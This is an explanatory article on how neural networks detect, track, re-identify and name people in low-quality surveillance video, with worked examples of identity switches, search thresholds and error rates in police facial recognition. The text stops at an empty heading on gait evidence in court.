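# Deep-learning suspect identification in low-quality surveillance video: detection, tracking and the reliability of identifications

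## How does software get from surveillance footage to a suspect's name?

Deep-learning suspect identification uses neural networks to find a person in recorded video and propose who that person is. A neural network is a program that learns a task from many examples, here images of people and faces, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Police use these programs mostly after a crime, to name a stranger seen in footage. This kind of search is usually called retrospective facial recognition. Every police force in England and Wales uses it, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the number of searches in 2024 at 252,798.

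The technology is close to faultless with good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that searches Britain's Police National Database. The right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches of a collection of about 180,000 images. But the pictures were sharp and well framed, and each of those searches was for someone whose photograph was in the collection. An investigator with a clip from a shop camera may have a blurred or badly framed image, and the person in it may not be in the database.

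### Finding, recognising again, naming

The phrase "facial recognition" often covers three jobs that need different information and go wrong in different ways.

Detection finds any people or faces in a video frame and marks each one with a rectangle, but it does not identify anyone.

Re-identification estimates whether two sightings show the same unnamed person, usually from the body and clothing. This is enough for much police work with video. Investigators typically want to know how a suspect arrived and left, where else the suspect appears, and whether the suspect met accomplices (Herrmann, 2018, *Video-to-Video Face Recognition for Low-Quality Surveillance Data*). An analyst can answer all of these questions without knowing the suspect's name.

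To identify someone in the strict sense, which means naming them, software must compare the footage with a gallery, a database of images of known people such as custody or driving-licence photographs. If the gallery has no image of the person, no search can produce the right name, however clear the video.

A detection error usually removes a person from the analysis. A re-identification error can place someone on a street where they never were. A naming error is the most far-reaching, since it can bring someone who appears nowhere in the footage into the investigation.

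### One clip, from the shop to the lead

Suppose a camera near the ceiling of a chemist's shop records someone sweeping perfume into a bag. The clip lasts 40 seconds at ten frames a second, or 400 still images, and three people walk through the shot.

The manager exports the clip by copying it from the shop's recorder into a file for the police. Recorders and export programs often compress the video a second time, and any detail they discard is missing from every later step. If the recorder's clock is wrong or the manager chooses the wrong camera, the police may receive footage that doesn't show the incident.

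A detector then processes the 400 frames and produces up to three rectangles in each. It may miss the thief behind a display stand, or put a rectangle round a cardboard model in an advertisement. Tracking software links the rectangles from frame to frame into tracks, a track being the sequence of detections that the software treats as one person. Three shoppers should give three tracks. When two of them cross in the aisle, however, the thief's track may continue on the other customer, an error known as an identity switch. This is a nasty one, because everything afterwards can work correctly and still lead to an innocent shopper. (On a clip this short an officer may well skip the software and do both jobs by eye. Herrmann described the viewing of surveillance video in 2018 as still mostly manual.)

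From the thief's track, software or an officer chooses the frame in which the face is largest, sharpest and most nearly turned to the camera. That still becomes the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit for a search. Police usually submit a single still, though Herrmann's method combines face data from a whole sequence of frames, so that one frame can supply what another lacks. Guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of North American police chiefs, call for an expert to judge first whether the image is fit for a search. But Britain's police inspectorate found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage. Even in good photographs, the National Physical Laboratory's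 testers found that a small face in the background could cause false recognitions, and they marked the eyes by hand in 28 images whose first results looked anomalous.

The software then reduces the face in the probe image to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embedding of every image in the gallery. According to POST, the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which measures how close the two embeddings are, not the probability that the images show the same person. The software returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring gallery images, in rank order, but all of them may show the wrong person. The operator can limit the list's length and set a threshold, a minimum score for inclusion.

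Whether a face search returns a person as a candidate can depend on the algorithm and on which of his photographs it compares. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) reconstruct one search from the court papers in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a lawsuit over the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match. A shop camera had yielded three stills, and the image that police submitted was rated "poor" in quality. The gallery held about 49 million driving-licence, identity-card and arrest photographs, and two commercial algorithms each returned 243 candidates. One algorithm ranked an expired licence photograph of Williams ninth but did not return his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery. The other algorithm returned neither photograph.

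A human examiner then compares the probe image with the candidates, feature by feature, and selects one or none. In Britain a specially trained operator does this first, and an investigating officer repeats the comparison. The police chiefs' guidelines call the review "arguably the most important" step. The software lists every candidate because the face resembles the probe image, so a resemblance found by the examiner is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Detroit analyst, for example, reported several features that Williams and the man in the still had in common.

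The process produces an investigative lead, a name that officers should then test against evidence such as alibis, phone records and other footage. British police class the lead as intelligence, not evidence, but Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found some investigators did not know this. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta and Bowyer, 2026) describes how police may place the gallery picture in a photo array, a set of photographs shown to a witness, whose choice may then lead directly to an arrest.

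### Mated and non-mated searches

Suppose the perfume thief has no police record and no picture in the gallery. The only correct result is then an empty list, because any candidate would be the wrong person. Specialists call this a non-mated search, and a search for someone who is in the gallery a mated search. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, treat the difference as a central problem of searching a gallery. The reason, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, is that the investigator cannot know beforehand which kind of search it is.

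A search can end in four ways.

| Person in the probe image | Result of the search | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In the gallery (mated) | The list includes the right person | True positive |
| In the gallery (mated) | The list does not include the right person | False negative, or miss |
| Not in the gallery (non-mated) | The list has at least one candidate | False positive |
| Not in the gallery (non-mated) | The list is empty | True negative |

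Two rates summarise the table. The true positive identification rate is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. Because the false positive rate counts searches rather than candidates, a search that returns fifty strangers adds no more to it than a search that returns one. The US standards institute NIST counts in the same way, except that a score exactly at the threshold also qualifies.

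Under these definitions, a search may count as a "true positive" even if it ranks the right person below 149 strangers. A mated search that returns only strangers counts as a miss and does not affect the false positive rate. Merino and colleagues also apply these terms to the examiner's final choice, which has different error rates from the software's list.

Lowering the threshold raises both the rate of correct identifications and the rate of false ones. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 91.9% of mated searches returned the right person at a threshold of 0.90, and no non-mated search returned anybody. At 0.70, 99.8% of mated searches returned the right person, but 32.6% of non-mated searches produced at least one false candidate. Without a threshold, the software always fills the candidate list, so the false positive identification rate is 100%. The near-perfect result of 3,510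 out of 3,513 came from searches with no threshold.

A third figure, the false match rate, is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. It has to be tiny to be useful, because even at one in a million, a search of 16.5 million images would return about 16 wrong ones on average. None of these rates gives the chance that a particular candidate is the right person, since that also depends on how often the people police search for are in the gallery.

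### Retrospective and live use

Live facial recognition starts instead with a watchlist, a limited set of people whom the police or courts want to find. Police put a camera in a public place, and software compares each passing face with the watchlist and alerts nearby officers within moments. Devon & Cornwall Police's policy on live use says that a retrospective search differs because somebody has chosen to submit a particular probe image. Nearly all passers-by are not on the watchlist, so a live system needs a threshold, whereas a retrospective system can return a ranked list for any face. Police also choose where to put a live camera, but they have to take a burglar's or shoplifter's picture from whatever camera was there. Error rates from live deployments are therefore a poor guide to searches with CCTV stills.

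### What makes footage poor

Most defects in surveillance video come from cheap cameras, limited storage and people who are not posing. A camera that covers a whole shop floor records faces at low resolution because most of its pixels cover shelves. Herrmann puts the typical width of a face in such footage at well below 40 pixels. Systems that record around the clock also have to compress their video to save space, and the usual formats do this by dropping fine detail that a casual viewer would hardly miss. Limited storage also leads to low frame rates, which leave fewer views of the face to choose from. At two frames a second, a camera may record no usable picture of a thief who glances up for a third of a second.

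In poor light, the camera must either expose each frame for longer, which blurs a moving face, or amplify a weak signal, which covers the face in random speckle. Strong sunlight causes hard shadows and overexposed patches. Many cameras have a fixed focus, so a person too near or too far away is blurred even when standing still.

The camera's angle can also make a face harder to match. A custody photographer has the subject face the lens, but a camera near the ceiling records foreheads, hair and the peaks of caps. Two pictures of the same face from very different angles may share only a small part of it. Scarves, sunglasses and hoods hide more, a problem known as occlusion. These problems usually occur together. The perfume thief might be small in the frame, moving, dimly lit and seen from above, in a recording that the shop's system has compressed.

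A common measure of the detail in a face image is the inter-eye distance, the number of pixels between the eyes. It was about 200 in the National Physical Laboratory's test pictures and averaged 101 in the mugshots that Merino and colleagues selected for their experiments. US forensic-science guidance that they cite says recognition systems typically work better at 64 to 128 pixels, but warns that 64 may be enough only under ideal conditions. The distance is far smaller in CCTV faces. In Pangelinan and colleagues' test images, a face 18 pixels wide has about 6 pixels between the eyes. At that ratio, which varies with how tightly the face is cropped, a face 40 pixels wide has roughly 13. That is about an eighth of the mugshot average, and because the loss applies to height as well as width, the CCTV face contains roughly one sixtieth as many pixels.

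Inter-eye distance can make some footage seem better than it is, because it measures the size of a face and not its sharpness. Enlarging a 13-pixel face until the eyes are 100 pixels apart adds no real detail. Similarly, blur can remove detail from a large face without changing the distance between the eyes. Pangelinan and colleagues applied a moderate blur to some of their mugshots and shrank others to 18 pixels, a size they chose because earlier work had found it roughly as harmful to recognition as that blur.

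## How do networks detect and track people, and what does poor video do to them?

The system can analyse the perfume thief from the chemist's shop only if a detector draws a box around them. A modern detector passes each frame through a neural network with many layers. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to larger patterns, such as a head above a pair of shoulders. For thousands of positions in the frame, the network outputs the corners of a possible box and a confidence value between 0 and 1. It typically outputs many overlapping boxes for one person in plain view, each shifted by a few pixels.

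Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't touch score 0. This step can also delete a real person's box, because when one shopper stands almost directly behind another, their boxes overlap about as much as two boxes around the same person would. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, got slightly better results on three datasets with an overlap limit of 0.8 than with the stricter 0.7.

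Finally, the software drops every box below a confidence cut-off. Someone who is small in the frame, dimly lit or blurred by movement shows few of the edges and textures that the network learned to associate with people. That person might score 0.35, while a well-lit shopper scores 0.9. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude the dimly lit person. Lowering it to 0.3 would include them, but also any coat rack, reflection or poster that scored above 0.3.

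In *Beyond the Survey*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with seven detectors on MOT17, a standard collection of videos from streets and shopping centres. As they raised the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy rose, peaked between 0.5 and 0.7, and then fell. They counted only people who were more than half visible, so the test left out some of the hardest cases in shop footage.

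Face detectors work in the same way on a much smaller target. An adult's head is roughly an eighth of their height, so a person 100 pixels tall has a face about 13 pixels high. Software may therefore follow a body through a whole clip without finding a face. In *Modular Multi-Face Tracking Geared Toward Face Recognition in Surveillance Videos*, Nascimento, Neto and Silva compared seven face detectors on 13 crowded videos. They used average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false boxes and has a maximum of 1. The best detector scored 0.786 but processed less than one frame a second. YOLO5Face was much faster and scored 0.767. Faceboxes came last with 0.689. It shrinks the image early to save time, which makes tiny faces hard to find. If anything, the comparison favoured Faceboxes, since it produced the reference boxes for ten of the videos, with human checking.

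### Linking boxes into tracks

Most trackers take these boxes as given and link them from frame to frame, an approach known as tracking by detection. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, stores each tracked box's position and size and how fast they are changing. It predicts where the box will be in the next frame by assuming that these rates stay constant. When a new detection arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the detected box.

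The tracker then compares every prediction with every new box and gives each pair a cost. The simplest cost is 1 minus the IoU, so a large overlap is cheap. Many trackers add appearance: a second network reduces the picture inside each box to an embedding, and the tracker compares it with the embedding stored for the track. After trying several ways of combining the two, Yang and colleagues settled on a weighted sum:

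cost = 0.7 × appearance distance + 0.3 × position distance

Next, the Hungarian algorithm (1955) finds the one-to-one pairing of tracks and boxes with the lowest total cost. On its own, it would pair a track with a box across the shop if nothing better were left, so trackers also reject any pair whose cost is too high. A box left without a track starts a provisional one, which the tracker confirms after two or three frames. If a track has no box, the filter keeps predicting its position for a limited time, about a second in Yang and colleagues' final version. Someone who stays hidden for longer gets a new track when they reappear.

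### How two shoppers swap tracks

Suppose the thief is walking right and a customer is walking left. Both boxes are 40 pixels wide, equally tall and at the same level in the frame. Their IoU depends only on the horizontal distance *d* between their centres, and equals (40 − *d*) / (40 + *d*) when *d* is at most 40 pixels.

The thief stops at pixel 120, face to face with the customer at pixel 160, beside a display stand. After several still frames, the filter estimates that both speeds are close to zero. The two then squeeze past each other behind the stand, and the detector misses both for five frames, or half a second. The filter has them almost stationary, so its predictions stay at 120 and 160. When they reappear, they have swapped sides, with the customer at 125 and the thief at 150. The overlaps are as follows.

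| | New box at 125 (the customer) | New box at 150 (the thief) |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's track, predicted at 120 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Customer's track, predicted at 160 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The correct pairing totals (1 − 0.14) + (1 − 0.07) = 1.79, while the wrong pairing totals (1 − 0.78) + (1 − 0.60) = 0.62. The Hungarian algorithm selects the pairing with the lower total, so the thief's track continues on the customer.

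In a clear colour recording, appearance could prevent the identity switch. Suppose the appearance distance is 0.2 between two pictures of the same person and 0.6 between pictures of different people. With the weights above, the correct pairing has a cost of 0.82 and the wrong one 1.03, so each track stays on the right person. If the recording is so dark and blurred that both shoppers are greyish smudges, the distances might be 0.4 and 0.5. The correct pairing then has a cost of 1.10 and the wrong one 0.89, so the tracker switches their identities again.

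When a track switches from a thief to a customer, the error also tends to last. In a common method that Yang and colleagues adopted, each new stored embedding is 90% the old one and 10% the embedding of the latest picture. After seven frames on the customer, the thief's share of the stored appearance is below half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). After 22 frames, or just over two seconds at ten frames a second, it is about a tenth. From then on, appearance matching helps to keep the track on the customer.

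### Which scores reveal a switch

Researchers test trackers on videos in which every person's true position and identity are known. They usually report three scores, and a track's switch from one person to another affects each score very differently. Suppose a clip has two people in view for 100 frames each, every box is perfect, and the two tracks swap people after frame 50.

MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy) adds up missed people, false boxes and identity switches, divides the sum by the number of true boxes, and subtracts the result from 1. The swap counts as two switches among 200 true boxes, so MOTA is 99%.

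IDF1 pairs each track with one person for the whole video and counts a box as correct only if it falls on that person. The score is twice the number of correct boxes divided by the number of true boxes plus the number of output boxes. Here it is 2 × 100 / (200 + 200), or 50%.

HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) is the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy, averaged over looser and stricter rules for how well a box must fit. Association accuracy is the number of frames that a track and a person share, divided by the number in which either appears. In the example, detection accuracy is 1 and association accuracy is 50/150, so HOTA is √(1 × 1/3), or about 58%.

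The identity switch lowers IDF1 the most, HOTA less, and MOTA hardly at all. The same pattern appears in real video. Yang and colleagues ran a basic tracker on DanceTrack, a collection of group dances by people in similar clothes. The tracker located nearly everyone but often assigned the wrong identity, so it scored 90.9% on MOTA and 52.6% on IDF1.

Tracking faces in crowds is harder still. Nascimento and colleagues' best system reached an IDF1 of 47.1% and made 2,038 identity switches in about ten minutes of video. Without any switches, its MOTA would have risen only from 33.5% to about 35.5%, because misses and false boxes made up nearly all the errors. Switch counts also include people who return under a new track number, which splits a person's track without mixing in anyone else.

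### From SORT to the trackers of 2026

SORT, published in 2016, used only the position and movement of boxes. DeepSORT added appearance embeddings in 2017. ByteTrack, published in 2022, matches the confident boxes first and then compares the leftover tracks with the low-confidence ones. This suits poor footage, because a dim figure that would normally fall below the cut-off can stay in the analysis if it appears where an existing track predicts somebody. The gain is usually modest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the second round of matching raised HOTA on MOT17 from 68.9 to 69.4.

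Yang and colleagues also measured how much a decade of such refinements had improved tracking. They started with a SORT-type tracker, tested additions one group at a time, and kept what worked best across three datasets, including MOT20, which shows dense crowds.

| | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people per training image | 21 | 127 | 8 |
| SORT-type tracker, HOTA | 63.9 | 66.4 | 53.3 |
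| Best combination, HOTA | 69.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

The lowest scores came from the videos of dancers, not the crowded videos. The dancers are few, but they look alike and change direction suddenly. The datasets differ in other ways, such as whether the camera moves, but the pattern suggests that a few shoppers in dark coats may be harder to follow than people on a busy pavement. Appearance alone worked poorly for tracking the dancers, with a HOTA of 31.6, compared with 60.2 for position alone and 62.9 for the two together.

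*Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) introduced HyperSSM, a tracker that scored a HOTA of 66.9 on MOT17, 65.2 on MOT20 and 65.7 on DanceTrack. Some end-to-end trackers, which train detection and linking together in one network, do better on dancers. Ma and colleagues report a HOTA of 69.0 for one of them, SambaMOTR, on DanceTrack's test videos. In their timings, end-to-end trackers run at roughly three to seven frames a second, against about eight for conventional trackers, but the slower speed matters little for a 40-second clip from a past theft.

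An investigator working after the event has another advantage, since software can use frames from both before and after people cross paths. SUSHI, an offline tracker, does this by linking short pieces of track into longer ones across the whole recording. But its results still depend on the detector. On MOT17, Ma and colleagues got a HOTA of 79.4 from SUSHI with YOLOX, a detector trained on pedestrian footage, but only about 42 with YOLOv11, a newer detector trained on a general collection of photographs. Eight other trackers scored no higher than 40.5 with YOLOv11.

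In Ma and colleagues' MOT17 tests, a better detector raised HOTA by 41.3% on average, while a second round of matching raised it by 4.2%. The gap is partly due to their comparing detectors of very unequal quality but testing only one small refinement of the tracker. Still, the YOLOv11 result is a warning for police software, because a detector that does well on street scenes may not do well on video from a shop ceiling. Benchmarks can hide this weakness because, as Yang and colleagues point out, most earlier studies trained on the first half of each video and tested on the second half, often with the same people in the same place. Yang and colleagues used separate videos for training and testing instead.

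### Measured losses in poor video

Most of these benchmarks use reasonably clear video. *VSE-MOT* (Du, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes research on tracking in low-quality footage as relatively scarce. The available figures cover some defects better than others.

How much low resolution harms detection and tracking depends on the software. *ATLASFusion* (2025) reports a test of multi-camera pedestrian tracking in which the picture was reduced from 1280 × 720 pixels to 640 × 360. One tracker, MVTr, fell to an IDF1 of 2.9% and a MOTA of zero, because its detector could no longer find the smaller figures reliably. The detection accuracy of the paper's own system fell only from 93.6% to 92.5%. This second result does not show that resolution is unimportant, because even the smaller picture is much better than a shop recording of a distant figure.

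With a milder loss of resolution, tracks break into fragments but are not lost entirely. In roadside scenes, mostly of vehicles, *RESOLVE* (2026) found more missed objects and less accurate boxes at low resolution, which fragmented tracks and made matching less certain where objects stood close together. Tracking of a fast truck also started later. In an investigation, a track that starts late could miss the moment when the suspect came through the door.

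Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of bad detections by adding errors to perfect ones. They deleted a fifth of the true boxes in a set of crowded videos, slightly shifted and resized the rest, and added false boxes at random. HOTA, MOTA and IDF1 all fell sharply for most of the eight trackers tested. They conclude that most current trackers rely on detections being nearly perfect. Real errors may do more harm than these random ones, since a dark corner hides the same person for many frames in a row.

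A low frame rate makes tracking harder because people move further between frames. A shopper who moves 10 pixels per frame at ten frames a second moves 50 pixels per frame at two frames a second. If the box around the shopper is 40 pixels wide, successive boxes no longer overlap. The Kalman filter can still predict the next position once it has a good estimate of velocity, but a new track has no estimate, and a shopper who turns round between frames makes the old one wrong. Published scores can understate the problem. According to *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026), one standard evaluation can give higher scores at lower frame rates because it scores fewer frames. The study therefore scored every run on the same one frame per second, whatever the input frame rate.

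Darkness weakens both detection and appearance matching. Suitable low-light footage with marked identities was lacking, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Tracking in the Dark*, built a dataset of aligned video pairs with a two-camera system. Their tracker strengthens the coarse shapes in a picture, which sensor noise affects less than fine detail. Du and colleagues degraded existing videos with a mixture of blur, shrinking and compression. Their tracker, which uses a network trained on pictures and captions to supply information about the whole scene, scored about 8% to 20% better than existing ones on such footage. Because the test mixes several defects, it doesn't show how much compression alone harms tracking.

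When a camera moves, every box shifts at once and the predicted positions are wrong. This affects phone and body-worn video most, though wind or vibration can also shake a fixed camera. Software can estimate the camera's movement from the background and correct for it. When Ma and colleagues did this on seven videos, identity switches fell from 729 to 448. Nearly all the benefit came from the videos with a moving camera.

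### Choosing a face from the track

For a face search, the software has to reduce a track to one or a few good pictures of the face. Nascimento and colleagues adapted a system that scores every detected face on the detector's confidence, the angle of the head and sharpness. They added resolution as a criterion, citing earlier work in which faces smaller than 32 × 32 pixels made recognition worse. The software sorts the faces into two usable grades and discards the rest.

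A new sharpness measure also replaced the old one. It slightly blurs a copy of the face and calculates the average difference between the copy and the original. Blurring changes a crisp face much more than one that was already blurred. It also greatly changes the random speckle in a dark recording, so a noisy face can score as sharp.

Choosing good frames helps recognition. In *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance*, a study with Dubai Police, Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues (2025) filmed about 600 volunteers with a CCTV camera. They trained a program to sort the faces into high and low quality from the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. When face recognition compared volunteers' CCTV images with their own reference photographs, it wrongly rejected 13.19% of the pairs without this filter and 0.04% with it. The improvement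 comes from leaving out the difficult pictures, so the filter doesn't help an investigator who has only difficult pictures of a suspect. The program also rescales all faces to a common size before judging them, so its score depends mainly on pose and little on resolution or blur.

The more serious failure follows an identity switch. Suppose the thief spends 60 frames looking down from under a cap, and the track then passes to the customer, who walks towards the camera for another 80. Any sensible quality score will be higher for the customer's face, because it measures how usable a picture is and not whether it shows the person who took the perfume. This error is more likely when thieves hide their faces, because almost anyone else on the track will provide a better picture.

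If a track switches from one person to another, software that combines the faces from the whole track, as Herrmann's method does, produces an embedding that mixes the two people. Repairing broken tracks adds another risk. Nascimento and colleagues' system compares the faces in separate tracks and joins two tracks if their similarity is high enough and clearly above that of the next-best candidates. It then changes the identity number on all the earlier detections, so one mistaken join can attach a stranger's whole path through the shop to the thief.

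An officer can catch many of these errors by playing the clip from the theft to the chosen frame and checking that the box stays on one person. Where a display stand or another shopper blocks the view, the officer has to compare clothing, shoes or bags before and after the gap. A still from the unbroken stretch of video that includes the theft is less likely to show the wrong person than a sharper image of a face from later in the track, but it may be too poor for a useful search.

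## How is a person followed across cameras when the face cannot be seen?

If the chemist's camera recorded no usable picture of the perfume thief's face, another camera may have one, perhaps at a bus stop or station entrance the thief passed on the way to or from the shop. Re-identification software searches footage from other cameras for the same person, mainly by body and clothing. Tracking within one camera relies heavily on position, but position helps much less between cameras because the thief may be out of view for ten minutes. The thief may also look different on reappearing at another angle and in different light.

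### How a network learns to match people

A re-identification network converts each picture of a person into an embedding. Researchers train it on pictures from several cameras, labelled to show which ones are of the same person. Training should give pictures of the same person similar embeddings and pictures of different people dissimilar ones.

A penalty for mistakes, called the loss, drives the training. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, use a common type. For a picture with one matching picture, it comes to:

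loss = −ln (e^(*s*/0.1) / sum of e^(*t*/0.1) over all the pictures compared)

Here *s* is the similarity to the matching picture, and *t* is the similarity to each picture, including the matching one. Suppose a picture of a woman has a similarity of 0.6 to another picture of her, 0.7 to a stranger in a similar coat, and 0.2 to someone who looks quite different. The fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.32. The training program then adjusts the network slightly to lower the loss, which raises the similarity between the two pictures of the woman and lowers the similarity to the stranger. Once the similarities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is only 0.02.

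If a person wears the same coat in every training picture, the network can achieve a low loss by learning to recognise coats. Nir and colleagues therefore train on pictures of different people who look alike and of the same person in very different outfits.

An investigator starts a search by marking the thief in the shop video. The software compares the embedding of this picture, the query, with those of people recorded by other cameras and ranks these people by their similarity to the thief. Researchers call the pictures from the other cameras a gallery too, although they show unnamed passers-by rather than known people from a police database.

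### Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) takes account of every picture of that person. Suppose other cameras caught the thief three times, and the software ranks those pictures 1st, 4th and 10th. The share of correct results down to each of those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10. The average of these three values, 0.6, is the query's average precision. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all queries.

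The same query is a complete success by rank-1 accuracy, even though the investigator would have to look through ten pictures to find all three sightings. mAP is therefore more useful for reconstructing a route.

### Why benchmark scores are too optimistic

The software scores highly on standard tests. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501, a widely used collection of pedestrian pictures. Even with cameras directly overhead, which capture no faces, Nir and colleagues' system reached 99.8% in a 2026 competition on colour pictures of people who had not changed clothes.

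Scores fall when people change clothes or the software meets unfamiliar cameras.

| Test | Rank-1 accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, standard test | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| PRCC, same clothes | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| PRCC, changed clothes | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| LTCC, some pictures in the same clothes | 93.8% | 67.7% |
| LTCC, changed clothes | 60.9% | 33.3% |
| MSMT17, after training only on Market-1501 | 54–61% | 40–48% |

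The PRCC and LTCC results come from Nir and colleagues. PRCC contains 221 people, each in two outfits, so the drop from 100.0% to 74.5% roughly shows how much the software depends on clothing. In the mixed LTCC test, rank-1 accuracy can hide this weakness. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) explains that some pictures in such a test show the person in the same clothes as the query, while others may not. One easy match is enough for a rank-1 success, but the harder pictures still lower the mAP. The software could similarly miss a thief who takes off a jacket between cameras.

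Models perform worse on new cameras because the viewpoint, background and lighting differ from those in training, according to *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, a survey by Lee, Park and colleagues (2025). The last row of the table gives the range of scores for three standard models in *CityGuard* (2026). These scores seem high compared with earlier work on the same pair of collections, so a police force that installs such software without retraining it may well get worse results. Lighting alone can mislead a model. *Thinking Before Matching* gives an example in which a conventional model's top result was a different person, a dark silhouette on a bicycle.

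Following a person across cameras is harder when the figure is small. DetReIDX, a collection of drone footage from the University of Beira Interior, shows 509 people from up to 120 metres away and in different clothes on different occasions. Some figures measure under ten pixels, which leaves little to compare except clothing colour.

Rank-1 tests also include only mated searches, whereas the thief may have turned the other way and never reached the station.

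### Searching by description

Sometimes the police have a witness's description but no picture to use as a query. A network can label everyone in the footage with attributes such as hair colour, type of coat and bag, and an officer can then filter for, say, a tall person in a dark coat with a red rucksack. Every extra attribute narrows the results but adds to the risk of missing the right person, whose rucksack may be out of sight. If the network labels each of four attributes correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 66% of the time.

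Language-based search lets the officer describe a person in a whole sentence. Researchers train one network on text and another on images so that the two produce similar embeddings for a picture and its description. The software then ranks images of people by how close their embeddings are to that of the sentence. *Human-centered Interactive Learning via MLLMs for Text-to-Image Person Re-identification* (2025) reports rank-1 accuracies of 71.6%, 60.1% and 56.6% for one such model on three benchmarks. Refining the description through questions and answers with a multimodal language model, which handles both text and pictures, raised these to 73.8%, 63.6% and 61.5%.

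A witness's description would probably work less well than those in the benchmarks, because the people who write benchmark descriptions typically have the picture in front of them. Even a perfect search by description finds everyone who fits it, and that could be many people if the description is "dark coat" and the footage was taken outside a station on a wet evening.

### Recognising a walk

Gait, the way a person walks, might still identify someone who has changed clothes. Many gait programs cut the person's silhouette out of each frame and use a network to reduce the sequence to an embedding. Others work directly on the colour frames.

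Results are good when a method is trained and tested on the same collection. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracies of 76.7% and 81.0% on two large collections. On CCPG, which includes people who change clothes, an earlier method listed in *Identity World Model* (2026) averages 88.6%.

Gait-recognition programs are much worse on unfamiliar footage. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) filmed 70 volunteers outdoors at distances of up to 100 metres, in two sessions several weeks apart, and tested four existing programs on the footage without retraining them. The best rank-1 accuracy for normal walking was 26.8% from a third-floor camera and 28.7% from ground level. When people wore a different jacket, the same two programs scored about 24%. A program trained on the colour pictures in CCPG scored 8.8% and 3.2% for normal walking, while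 guessing would give 1.4%. The test was demanding because it always compared people walking in different directions relative to the camera, but a suspect's angle to the camera will also vary in real surveillance footage.

### BRIAR and recognition at long range

The largest effort to recognise people by the whole body is BRIAR, run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. According to IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2025), it began in November 2021 as a 48-month project to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) notes that even humans find it very hard to identify people in aerial footage.

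*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system developed under the programme. It computes separate similarity scores for face, gait and body shape, and gives more weight to whichever is clearer in the video. Unlike ordinary re-identification, it searches a gallery of known people. In the main test, the gallery held 424 people who appeared in the probe videos and 675 who did not.

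The following results are for long-range or elevated video in which the face was hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. The last column uses a threshold that gives a false positive identification rate of 1%.

| Evidence used | Right person among the top 20 | Right person missed at the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 82.5% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| All three | 91.0% | 69.3% |

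The combined system put the right person among the top 20 in 91.0% of searches, but each of those lists also contained strangers. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold high enough to exclude nearly all strangers, the system missed the right person more than two-thirds of the time. Both results are much better than those of FarSight's earlier version, which found 62.0% of people in the top 20 and missed 91.1% at the threshold.

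Gait worked far better here than in Komaty and colleagues' test, but the measures differ, and ranking the right person in the top 20 is easier than ranking them first. FarSight had also been trained on other people from the same BRIAR collections, so the test conditions resembled those in its training data. Its gallery was unusually extensive, with an average of about 90 still images and 11 video tracks per person. Police have far less material on most suspects, and a custody photograph contains no information about gait.

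The face scores in the table are surprisingly high for video with "unusable" faces. *TransFIRA+* (2026) also found that modern networks can still recognise people in many BRIAR frames that look badly degraded. Investigators may therefore give up on faces too quickly, though the high miss rate is a reason not to rely on face recognition.

NIST has independently tested FarSight's face recognition, with one frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. FarSight missed 32% of people at the 1% threshold, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, a set of slides by Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), lists re-identification, body and gait recognition, and clothing as out of scope. The results are therefore little evidence of how well FarSight can search without a face. Other researchers cannot easily test this because, as Komaty and colleagues point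 out, access to the BRIAR data is highly restricted.

### Gait evidence in court

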